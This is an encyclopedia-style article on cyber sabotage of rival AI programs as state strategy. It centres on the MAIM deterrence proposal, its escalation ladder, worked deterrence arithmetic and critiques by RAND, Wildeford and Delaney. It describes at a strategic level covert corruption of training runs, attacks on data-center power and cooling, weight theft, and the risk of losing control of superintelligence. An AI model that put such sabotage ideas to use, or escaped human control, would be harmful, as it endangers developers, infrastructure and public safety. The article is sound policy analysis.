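# Cyber sabotage of rival AI development programs as a state strategy

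## What sabotaging an AI program means and how the idea arose

Cyber sabotage of a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) program is the use of computer operations by one state to slow, corrupt or destroy another's effort to build the most capable AI. Espionage, by contrast, takes information and leaves the target running. Strategists took up the idea of sabotage in the mid-2020s. Some had concluded that a state with far better AI than any other could dominate its rivals, or lose control of what it had built, so its rivals would have reason to stop it first. Some now propose using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, while others think that making the threat would bring a conflict closer.

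Two terms recur throughout the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### The parts of a frontier AI project

Such an operation targets a frontier AI project, which is an effort by a company or a state to build the most capable AI models. The project includes the chips, data centers, software, data and staff used in that effort. Companies run the best-known projects, so a state that attacked one would usually be attacking a private firm.

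The physical side of an AI program starts with specialized chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia supplies many of them and depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure*. The chips sit in data centers, warehouse-like buildings that hold long rows of server racks. According to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, training a model can take a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs. A rack of GPUs can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors, and a single training run may soon need a gigawatt, enough for a city. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so cooling matters as much as the power supply, and some of the larger sites use up to five million gallons of water a day.

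An attacker can take a large cluster offline without touching the chips by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

The rest of the project is information and people. A training run is the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data. The model starts as a huge set of numbers with no useful content. Training software feeds it some data, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the numbers to shrink the error, and repeats. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Developers save checkpoints, copies of the half-trained model from which the run can restart. After a power failure, they lose the work since the last checkpoint and the time repairs take. Unnoticed data corruption is worse, because every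 checkpoint saved afterwards may carry the damage.

The project also continues after a training run ends. Developers use finished models in their own research, and Brookings counts the data centers that run models for this purpose as frontier facilities, along with those that train them. It also notes that training once dominated spending on computing but now appears to be a shrinking share of it. An attacker who ruined one training run would therefore leave much of the project intact.

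### Kinds of attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) ranks hostile acts against an AI project from mild to severe on an "escalation ladder".

- **Espionage** is the lowest step. Spies read a developer's internal messages, get into its employees' devices, or watch its facilities.
- **Covert sabotage** comes next. Hackers or insiders quietly degrade the training process, so that the finished model disappoints and its makers may not know why. The comparison that Hendrycks and his co-authors draw is with Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment program.
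- **Overt cyberattacks** hit something whose failure nobody can miss, such as a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
- **Kinetic attacks** are physical, such as a missile strike on the data center.

Above all of these the authors put broader hostilities, including threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

The steps are less cleanly separated than a ladder suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues place the theft of model weights on the same step as covert sabotage, although a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in working order, which makes the act espionage on the usual definition. (Their reason is presumably that a stolen copy can wipe out the owner's lead, and wiping out a lead is much of the point of sabotage.)

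Some things that China and the United States already do to each other's AI industries are not sabotage. Chinese organizations, for example, train models on the output of American ones, a practice known as distillation, which copies but does no damage. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found these organizations using increasingly sophisticated methods of distillation.

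American export controls on chips slow Chinese developers, perhaps by a lot. Moonshot, a Beijing company, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to grow to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A saboteur would want this kind of delay, but Washington imposes export controls openly and under its own law, without breaking into anyone's systems.

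### Prevention, preemption and deterrence

Strategists also classify attacks by timing. A preemptive attack responds to an attack believed to be imminent, whereas a preventive attack stops a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Sabotaging an AI project before it has produced anything its owner could use as a weapon is preventive, and *Superintelligence Strategy* uses that word. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the short version for a general audience, uses "preemptive" instead. The choice of word makes some difference because governments and lawyers have generally been more willing to excuse preemption than prevention, which relies on a forecast that may be wrong.

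Hendrycks and colleagues take their precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, though neither attack took place.

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, as when a company makes its data centers harder to break into. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation, such as a government's promise to answer any break-in with sanctions or a counterattack. Mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate even after being struck, rested on punishment.

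Threats to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance are hard to classify as either denial or punishment. "We will disable your project before you finish it" looks like denial, because the rival would not get the dominance it seeks. Yet the TIME article would have the United States make clear that a destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation", which suggests punishment. An attack has to stop the project to work as denial, but to work as punishment it only has to do enough harm to make the attempt not worthwhile.

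### From a call for a halt to a debate in Washington

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, made an early and widely read argument for backing limits on AI with force. He wanted nobody to win the AI race and called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME, he wrote that nuclear-armed countries should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs.

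*Superintelligence Strategy* followed two years later, in March 2025, and proposed using the threat for a different purpose, to hold off a rival state. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently startled American policymakers with its R1 model. Among other things, the three feared an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors, because it might give the first country to start one a lead that nobody could close. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals meet any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

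Academic institutions were soon working on related questions. In September 2025, Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers it had commissioned with the research organization RAND.

The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). But in a Hoover Institution working paper dated June 2, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries, and he described both the race between companies and the race between the superpowers as barely controlled (Ferguson 2026).

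An August 27 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought the question of intervention into mainstream policy advice. It recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China and preparations to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Press coverage was blunter. The headline of *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presents the CNAS author as ready to consider bombing Chinese data centers, but the article's summary line mentions only preparing drills.

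### Who is ahead in late 2026

The United States leads in AI development, so American companies are the most likely targets of anyone who wants to hold back the front-runner. According to an index by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

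In July a new model from Moonshot, Kimi K3, cast doubt on these estimates. It beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), which led Axios to title its article *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But a week later it trailed the best American models in tests of hacking, the skill most relevant to sabotage. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, the American models ran code of their own choosing on the target about 20 times, while Kimi K3 never succeeded in doing so.

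Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap in performance rather than months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from October, put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That can be consistent with a gap of several months, since gaining a few points near the top of a scale can take half a year. By late November, the press was reporting that the gap might grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

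This evidence reasonably suggests an American lead of roughly six to nine months, with little or no lead in some kinds of coding. But the comparisons are based on models that outsiders can test, so a government worried about a secret project would learn little from them.

### Whether it has happened

As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that any state has sabotaged a rival's frontier AI project.

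It is hard to judge how reassuring that is. Covert sabotage works by looking like ordinary failure, which is common in AI training. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the outcome of a training run is difficult to predict even when the software has no bugs. The victim of a good operation might blame bad luck, and a company that did find an intruder could have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

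In the nearest public case, Iranian drones hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, on March 1, 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported the company's statement that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Banks and payment platforms lost services. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran went on to declare eighteen large technology companies legitimate military targets, according to the Modern War Institute.

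These were physical attacks on commercial cloud sites during a war. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guard chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations, a different motive from slowing anyone's AI research. The strikes still show that a state at war will target data centers. Experts who spoke to Axios for *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) thought that sites inside the United States could also be vulnerable to both cyberattacks and physical strikes, and that the Pentagon had little spare capacity to replace what it lost.

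Views on how states should approach sabotage of AI programs fall into roughly four groups. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that mutual threats of sabotage can keep any country from bidding for AI dominance, and that governments should prepare to carry them out. Advocates of restraint want states to forgo such attacks and work instead on making their own AI projects and societies harder to harm. A third group, whose view is closest to Yudkowsky's, accepts sabotage only to enforce an international agreement that limits AI development. Some national security analysts want their own government to plan and rehearse an intervention against a rival's AGI project as a contingency.

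## The case for deterrence through mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for MAIM on the grounds that a superintelligence in one country endangers every other country, whether or not its makers can control it. They therefore expect other governments to try to disable the project before it succeeds. They hope that a government that understands this will not seek a monopoly on superintelligence, because it should not expect to win one.

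### Why rivals would step in

If the makers of a superintelligence do keep control of it, they would command huge numbers of artificial scientists and engineers, all better than the human ones. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect a state with this advantage to develop and field new weapons much faster than anyone else, and they worry more about that speed than about any particular weapon. A nuclear arsenal might not protect the state's rivals. In a podcast interview with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks suggested that AI might make the oceans transparent enough to expose missile submarines, or might design a missile defense that works. Either would leave a country less able to strike back after a nuclear attack.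 Promises would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use its superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

Human oversight would be minimal during an intelligence recursion, and Hendrycks and Khoja think this raises the risk that no state will control the resulting AI. Losing control of it would endanger everyone, so even allies of the country developing it would have grounds to object.

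These two dangers influence different governments. A government that seriously feared losing control of its own project would hold back without any foreign threat, so MAIM has to deter the governments that are confident they can keep control. The danger of losing control also increases the number of potential saboteurs, because it gives a motive to countries that would not mind the leading country winning.

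All this assumes that a lead in AI can grow into domination. The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt it, since the United States and China are only months apart. The answer from Hendrycks and Khoja is that a recursion could stretch a small gap very quickly. *Superintelligence Strategy* has an illustration: a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if all those copies made the whole effort only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. At that rate a country that started seven months ahead, roughly the American lead over China, would be 34 months ahead after three months of recursion, because it would have made 30 months of progress while its rival made three. (This assumes that the speedup arrives at once, and that the rival neither steals the results nor starts a recursion of its own.)

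Rivals also need a way to interfere, and Hendrycks and Khoja think several exist. Security at most AI companies is lax, the largest data centers are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, and the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down in the race. Experts disagree about how much damage a cyberattack could do.

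### Weighing a bid for superintelligence

Suppose a hypothetical government can either start a fully automated research program next year or carry on with ordinary AI development. Using made-up values, ordinary development is worth 0, a monopoly on superintelligence is worth 100, and losing control of superintelligence is worth −500. Having rivals disable the program is worth −20, because of the wasted money and the damage to the rest of the country's AI work. The government estimates a 10 percent risk of losing control if the program runs to the end.

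With no interference, the program's expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so the government goes ahead. Let *p* be the chance that rivals disable the program in time. The expected value becomes 40 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p*, or 40 − 60*p*, which is negative once *p* passes two thirds. Rivals can therefore deter the government without being certain of success, as long as the government believes their chance of success is above two thirds.

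The threshold moves a great deal with what the government believes.

| What the government believes | Chance of sabotage needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| The risk of losing control is 10 percent | About 67 percent |
| There is no risk of losing control | About 83 percent |
| The risk is 10 percent, but sabotage would cost nothing beyond the program itself | Nothing short of certainty |
| The risk is 10 percent, and holding back would let a rival win, at a cost of 50 | No threat is enough |

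Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses about as much by halting its program as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer in part that the threat should target especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so that a state could avoid sabotage by choosing a safer method without giving up AI. They add that a state determined to press on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research.

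In the last row, the government expects to lose 50 if it holds back and only 20 if it tries and fails, so it tries even when failure is certain. MAIM can deter such a government only by changing what the government expects its rivals to do. The government has to believe that its own threats of sabotage will hold its rivals back too, so the sabotage has to be mutual.

### Up the ladder

In an April 2025 TED talk, which appears in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, Schmidt described the race to superintelligence from the side of a country six months behind. He said that would be a decent position in most industries, but here the leader's rate of improvement keeps rising and the follower never catches up. In his scenario, the follower tries to steal the leader's code. If that fails, it sends in human spies, then tries to alter the leader's model, and bombs the data center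 if nothing else works. Schmidt said people were already discussing preemption among nuclear opponents, and guessed the problem was about five years off. Fortune (2025) reported that he repeated the scenario in a keynote that June.

The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* has similar rungs, with one important addition. Espionage comes first because every later step depends on it: a state has to know which project to worry about and how far along it is. Hendrycks thinks that China already has this. He told Frazier that American AI is "basically an open book", partly because of weak security and partly because a good share of the top researchers at American companies are Chinese nationals, whom Beijing could pressure when they visit their families. (He was careful to say that he was not calling them spies.)

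Covert sabotage, the next step, could target chip factories as well as the training process. It delays a project without starting a dispute, but it does little to deter rivals, since a developer that sees only a disappointing model has no reason to think a foreign government objects to its plans.

In Schmidt's story, a state goes directly from tampering with the model to bombing the building. The paper puts overt cyberattacks between these steps. The owner cannot miss such attacks, so they can serve as a message. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use increasingly severe interventions to signal to a rival their growing discomfort and willingness to go further.

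Kinetic attacks come next. Hendrycks and colleagues include them because some leaders may consider them, not because they expect them to be needed. States would turn to broader hostilities if nobody could stop a project directly. Hendrycks and Khoja describe how a conflict might get that far. If a rival has continued despite milder attacks, refused to negotiate and fortified its data centers, other states will know that its intentions are hostile and "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify those steps.

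Proponents prefer cyberattacks mostly because they keep the conflict small. Hendrycks told Frazier that a physical strike would be extremely escalatory and "pretty needless", since an attacker can get the same result by disabling the power plant that supplies the data center. Good cyber weapons also make the threat easier to believe. A government that has only missiles can threaten only an act of war, and its rival may decide that it is bluffing. Some cyberattacks leave few traces, so the attacker can expect less diplomatic trouble.

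That last advantage is hard to reconcile with another part of the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's willingness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes an attack on an AI project for the start of a war. But a covert attack comes with no explanation, so a victim that discovers it has to guess its purpose. States could perhaps reconcile the two by announcing the policy and concealing the operations, much as some governments acknowledge having cyber forces but don't disclose what those forces do.

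### Does this regime already exist?

The authors make a claim about how the world works and also propose changes to it. Readers can accept either one without the other.

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM is already the default, meaning that a state that bids for an AI monopoly today can expect its rivals to disable the project. The TIME version makes the weaker claim that MAIM becomes the default as countries recognize the possibility. Hendrycks was more cautious still in the interview with Frazier, two weeks after the paper came out. He said he was describing "where the world might be at later" and did not think the idea had been on China's radar. By September 2025, he and Khoja were telling readers to assume that Chinese analysts understood the strategic importance of AI as well as American ones did, but they did not cite any Chinese analyst.

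The paper's version of deterrence seems to be a forecast. States probably can sabotage each other's AI projects to some degree, and they have reasons to prepare. But deterrence also requires the developer to expect an attack and change its plans because of it. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI on how much AI could speed up AI research. Those companies are not behaving as though they expect foreign governments to disable their projects for attempting it. Hendrycks and Khoja also use a less comforting name for the default, "unstructured preemption", in which states may well attack each other's projects but have agreed on nothing that would keep the attacks rare or limited.

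In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are not advocating attacks, but they do want governments to act. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, the fund's director, Varun Krovi, called the paper "a call to action" and urged policymakers to carry it out. The two statements are compatible, since a government can prepare an attack in the hope of never making it. Still, a government that followed the advice would have more ways to sabotage its rivals than it has now.

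### What the authors want states to do

Hendrycks and Khoja say that more stable forms of MAIM would include verification and enforcement, but that minimal forms would need no new treaty. A government could therefore start with a minimal form on its own.

A state could start by making its escalation ladder clear, so that rivals know which activities would draw which response. The main proposed red line is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as a threshold because the word is too vague to guide anyone, but they do not insist on precision. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying how destructive, and rivals still seem unwilling to test the threshold. Critics doubt that outsiders could tell when a developer had crossed such a line, an objection raised in AI Frontiers'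 *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

The government would also expand its options for cyberattack and improve its spying on foreign projects. It would keep AI chips away from smugglers. Deterrence works on governments that want to survive, but according to the paper, extremist groups and reckless regimes may not respond to threats in the same way.

Hendrycks argues that data centers should be built in remote places. He borrows this from "city avoidance", the Cold War idea that the superpowers should aim their missiles at each other's military bases rather than cities. The main worry is a power plant that supplies both a data center and a town. An attacker who shut it down to stop a training run would also cut power to homes and hospitals, and the victim's government would be under pressure to respond.

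Other measures need the rival's cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to let each other see enough of their AI projects to tell a destabilizing one from a data center that merely runs chatbots for the public, and they think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand this. Their model is the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, under which members allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their own territory. They also offer a more speculative idea, that AI could do some of the inspecting. An AI program inside the data center would examine the code and the commands that operators run, then report only whether the site was complying with the rules, whereas a human inspector would learn secrets and might pass them on. Finally, they suggest joint off-switches, which would give states shared control over whether a project keeps running and so less reason to break into a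 rival's systems to stop it.

One unusual proposal is that states should agree to limit how well they protect their data centers. It is modeled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's missiles. The reasoning was that a country with good enough defenses could strike first without fearing retaliation, so both were safer if neither had such defenses. (The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.) Similarly, a state that buried its data centers deep underground might feel free to start an intelligence recursion.

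Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that burying data centers would work well. They estimate that it would take three to five times as long as building above ground and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. The builders would have to find a way to cool the world's largest supercomputer, hackers and disloyal employees could still get at it, and rivals would have years to sabotage construction. They still want an agreement against it, because even a rumor of fortification might frighten a rival into acting early. Others doubt that staying vulnerable would reassure anyone.

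Hendrycks extends the idea to information security. He told Frazier that he was not urging American companies to make themselves impenetrable to foreign governments. Doing so would take many years and hurt their competitiveness, since they would have to do without many of their foreign staff, and he thought it would also make the world less stable. But the same strategy has a second part, on keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, for which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* says that developers must guard model weights like classified intelligence. To follow both pieces of advice, a company would have to keep out criminals and terrorists while leaving its work visible to the Chinese intelligence services. That may be possible, because those services are much more capable, but it would be a strange goal for a security team, and anything a foreign service copied might spread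 to others.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name MAIM invites comparison with the nuclear doctrine of MAD, but its inventors are now somewhat cautious about that comparison. Hendrycks told Frazier that he used the acronym largely as an allusion. In their September 2025 essay, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that many critics wrongly hold MAIM to the standards of MAD.

MAD rests on retaliation, so the victim of a nuclear attack needs to know who attacked and needs a secure second strike, meaning weapons that survive the attack. Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM offers neither reliable retaliation nor reliable attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because it works by preemption. Rivals disable a project once they see it as an imminent threat, without waiting for its owner to attack them. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

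The point about the second strike seems right, since a country can sabotage a rival's AI project even if its own has been destroyed or never existed. This makes MAIM more lopsided than MAD. Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first, so it has much to gain from stopping others and hardly anything of its own to lose to the same kind of attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI program might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

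Attribution is less simple. A developer who believes a project will be sabotaged has reason not to start it, whoever the saboteur is. The worked example above includes the chance of sabotage but not the saboteur's identity. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use early attacks to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. For this to work, the rival has to know that it has been attacked, and usually by whom, or it will not know whose line it crossed or whom to negotiate with. Their answer therefore works better for the threat of sabotage than for its use as a signal.

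Some of the comparisons MAIM's proponents use still rely on retaliation. In the interview with Frazier, Hendrycks explained MAIM partly by pointing out that China could take down an American power grid but does not, because the United States would probably do the same to China. This kind of deterrence, by punishment, does depend on attribution.

Hendrycks and Khoja also set a lower bar for MAIM than for MAD, which has helped prevent nuclear war for decades. MAIM only has to hold off destabilizing projects, and the conflict they would cause, for some years until states can move to a verifiable system. They argue that it can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival, as long as it slows the rival down and makes the rival's intentions plain. This lower bar protects MAIM from some objections but makes failure harder to recognize, because supporters could count a three-year delay as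 a success even if the rival went on to build superintelligence.

### The strategies that the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM with three other policies. Under the hands-off policy, AI companies would have no duty to test their models for dangerous abilities, could sell chips to anyone who can pay, and would keep publishing their model weights. The authors object that this would give anyone who wanted it the means to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Hendrycks also does not expect companies to restrain themselves. He told Frazier that competitive pressure largely determines what they do, whatever their leaders say about safety.

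Another policy is for one country to win outright. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) traces how the idea of a government-led "Manhattan Project" for AI spread. People in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought it to a wide audience with a manifesto in June 2024. An official commission that advises Congress on China later endorsed it. Hendrycks thinks the original Manhattan Project is a poor model because nobody could keep the new one secret. Satellites would spot an enormous data center in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. The plan also needs a large lead, and he told Frazier that the United States could no longer count on one. China would know about the project and have a motive to attack it before it finished.

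The third policy is a voluntary moratorium, in which states agree to stop developing AI, either immediately or when their models show some dangerous ability. Hendrycks and colleagues call this implausible because armed forces want the dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would therefore continue too.

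Support for holding back on AI development grew in late 2026. In September, Amodei called for companies to make AI more capable at a slower pace. His proposal includes outside evaluators inside the companies, common safety standards among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, scorned the proposal but reported that nearly everyone had suddenly agreed with it. Two months later Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argued that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

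Hendrycks and Khoja might agree about where this should end up, but they object to relying on goodwill to get there. They argue that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless someone can detect and stop violations, and that spies and saboteurs will have to do this until inspectors can. They expect states to accept inspections mainly because the alternative is a dangerous standoff. Hendrycks does not rule out superintelligence permanently. He told Frazier that states might accept it much later if they pursued it jointly or had a clear arrangement for sharing the benefits.

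## The case for restraint and resilience instead

MAIM's best-known critics share its proponents' fear that a race to superintelligence could end in war, but they doubt that threats of sabotage would make war less likely. Several want the United States to make its own AI industry hard to cripple instead, promise not to attack China's, and prepare for the harm advanced AI might do.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

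RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published an early critique, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, on March 13, 2025. They do not find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr restated the critique in 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and proposed an alternative.

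Several American companies are near the frontier, so stopping one would leave the others running. This weakens the argument that supporters of MAIM would presumably make, that an attacker only has to disable the project closest to dominance, perhaps by cutting off its power, and doesn't need to hit hundreds of targets. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, Mueller says he thinks the size and diversity of the American industry already make it difficult to attack effectively.

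The RAND critics object that halting a program is about as bad for a state as having it attacked, so even a credible threat might not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would at least slow a determined rival and expose its intentions. The claim about intentions is doubtful, because a government that had just been attacked would probably fortify its data centers whatever it was planning, and outsiders could not learn much from that.

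Mazarr also points out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years, according to most projections. They add that if waiting for a recursion does leave too little time, inspections could help states enforce earlier red lines.

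The RAND critics consider instability the worst of the problems. Since nobody knows which advance would make a rival's AI dangerous, each government would watch the other's projects with near paranoia and might attack over a misreading. The critics call this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers exist but blame the race, not MAIM, since states would fear one another's projects even if nobody had proposed a policy of sabotage. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a race without MAIM would be calm, but it leaves open whether a declared policy, along with the hackers and spies to carry it out, would make a nervous government more or less likely to strike by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would make a mistaken strike less likely, because rivals would have discussed beforehand what they would not tolerate. The RAND critics expect the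 opposite, because both sides would have committed themselves to starting a fight over ambiguous evidence.

The two groups also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and his co-authors called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say those words describe the pursuit of dominance, and that sabotaging such a project is self-defense. They concede that few people yet see building a superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect this to change as people come to understand its implications. They compare this to MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930 but later became respectable.

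The self-defense argument for sabotage works if the target is trying to dominate everyone else, but a company training a model to sell could look much the same from abroad. Self-defense may also fail as a legal justification, since Mueller notes that a merely preventive war is usually illegal.

### How much of nuclear deterrence carries over

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work and conclude that MAIM lacks four of them and might lack the other three.

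| What makes nuclear deterrence work | Does MAIM have it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can mistake the act that triggers a response | No. AI improves in small steps, and none of them resembles a missile launch |
| The other side can see the danger coming | No. A state might hide its project, or outsiders might misjudge what its AI can do |
| Everyone knows who attacked | No. AI could imitate another country's methods |
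| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Unclear |
| Retaliation almost always succeeds | Unclear. The target could rebuild its data centers or move its training elsewhere |
| Weapons do not slip out of their owners' control | Unclear. Advanced AI might |
| Both sides understand the situation | Not yet |

Some of these comparisons are flawed. A commenter on the essay who defended MAIM pointed out that Wildeford and Delaney sometimes treat it as a contest in which each side's AI attacks the other. MAIM works by preemption, so attribution and a secure second strike matter less to it than to MAD. But the commenter agreed that poor visibility and uncertain success make MAIM less stable than MAD, and thought these problems were manageable for now, while security is terrible and there are few frontier data centers, but would need attention later.

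Wildeford and Delaney make a better argument about credibility, that a state might be able to deter the sabotage itself. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders would therefore run some risk of nuclear war if they disabled an American AI project, and they might prefer to risk American domination.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat as evidence that red lines can work without being precise. They may be right, but the example is awkward for them because Hendrycks's preferred way to stop a data center is to disable its power plant. If the threat of a nuclear response keeps foreign hackers away from American power plants, it also protects the data centers those plants supply.

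Wildeford and Delaney mention that the United States could instead harden its AI projects, make their progress difficult for rivals to judge, and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines. It would also preserve the chance of an outright American victory, and of using AI to make the world more liberal and democratic, which MAIM would give up. This policy is far less restrained than the RAND proposal, which would also harden American data centers but is meant to make China feel safer. China would hardly feel safer if the United States were protecting a bid for victory.

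### Delaney's three claims

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates MAIM the prediction from MAIM the recommendation, which critics and supporters have sometimes confused. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) For simplicity he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur. In his version the prediction depends on three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI.
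2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

If all three hold, sabotage or the threat of it will keep the United States from developing ASI alone. The recommendation also needs an argument that the safest likely path is for the two countries to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage.

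Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose its power. If China does expect this, he sees about a 60 percent chance of an effective Chinese attack, and if that attack happens, about a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25 percent chance that MAIM happens as predicted.

The same figures imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does the damage and the United States refuses to back down. For every three cases in which sabotage leads to American restraint, two lead to a continued race or something worse, which is a poor ratio for a policy meant to keep the peace. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, though, and he counts only attacks that cause a real delay. They therefore leave out the best outcome under MAIM, in which the threat is enough and nobody attacks.

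His reasons for doubt are mostly about what governments would believe. Influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might not anticipate the danger. It might also expect to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American models. American leaders might dismiss China's warnings as a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little.

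Delaney also considers whether the United States could reassure China in advance. It could, for example, write into the specifications of its AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments, and must block any attempt to build a new AI without the same rule. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to constrain itself this much. Ordinary promises would reassure China even less, because nobody can hold a dominant country to them.

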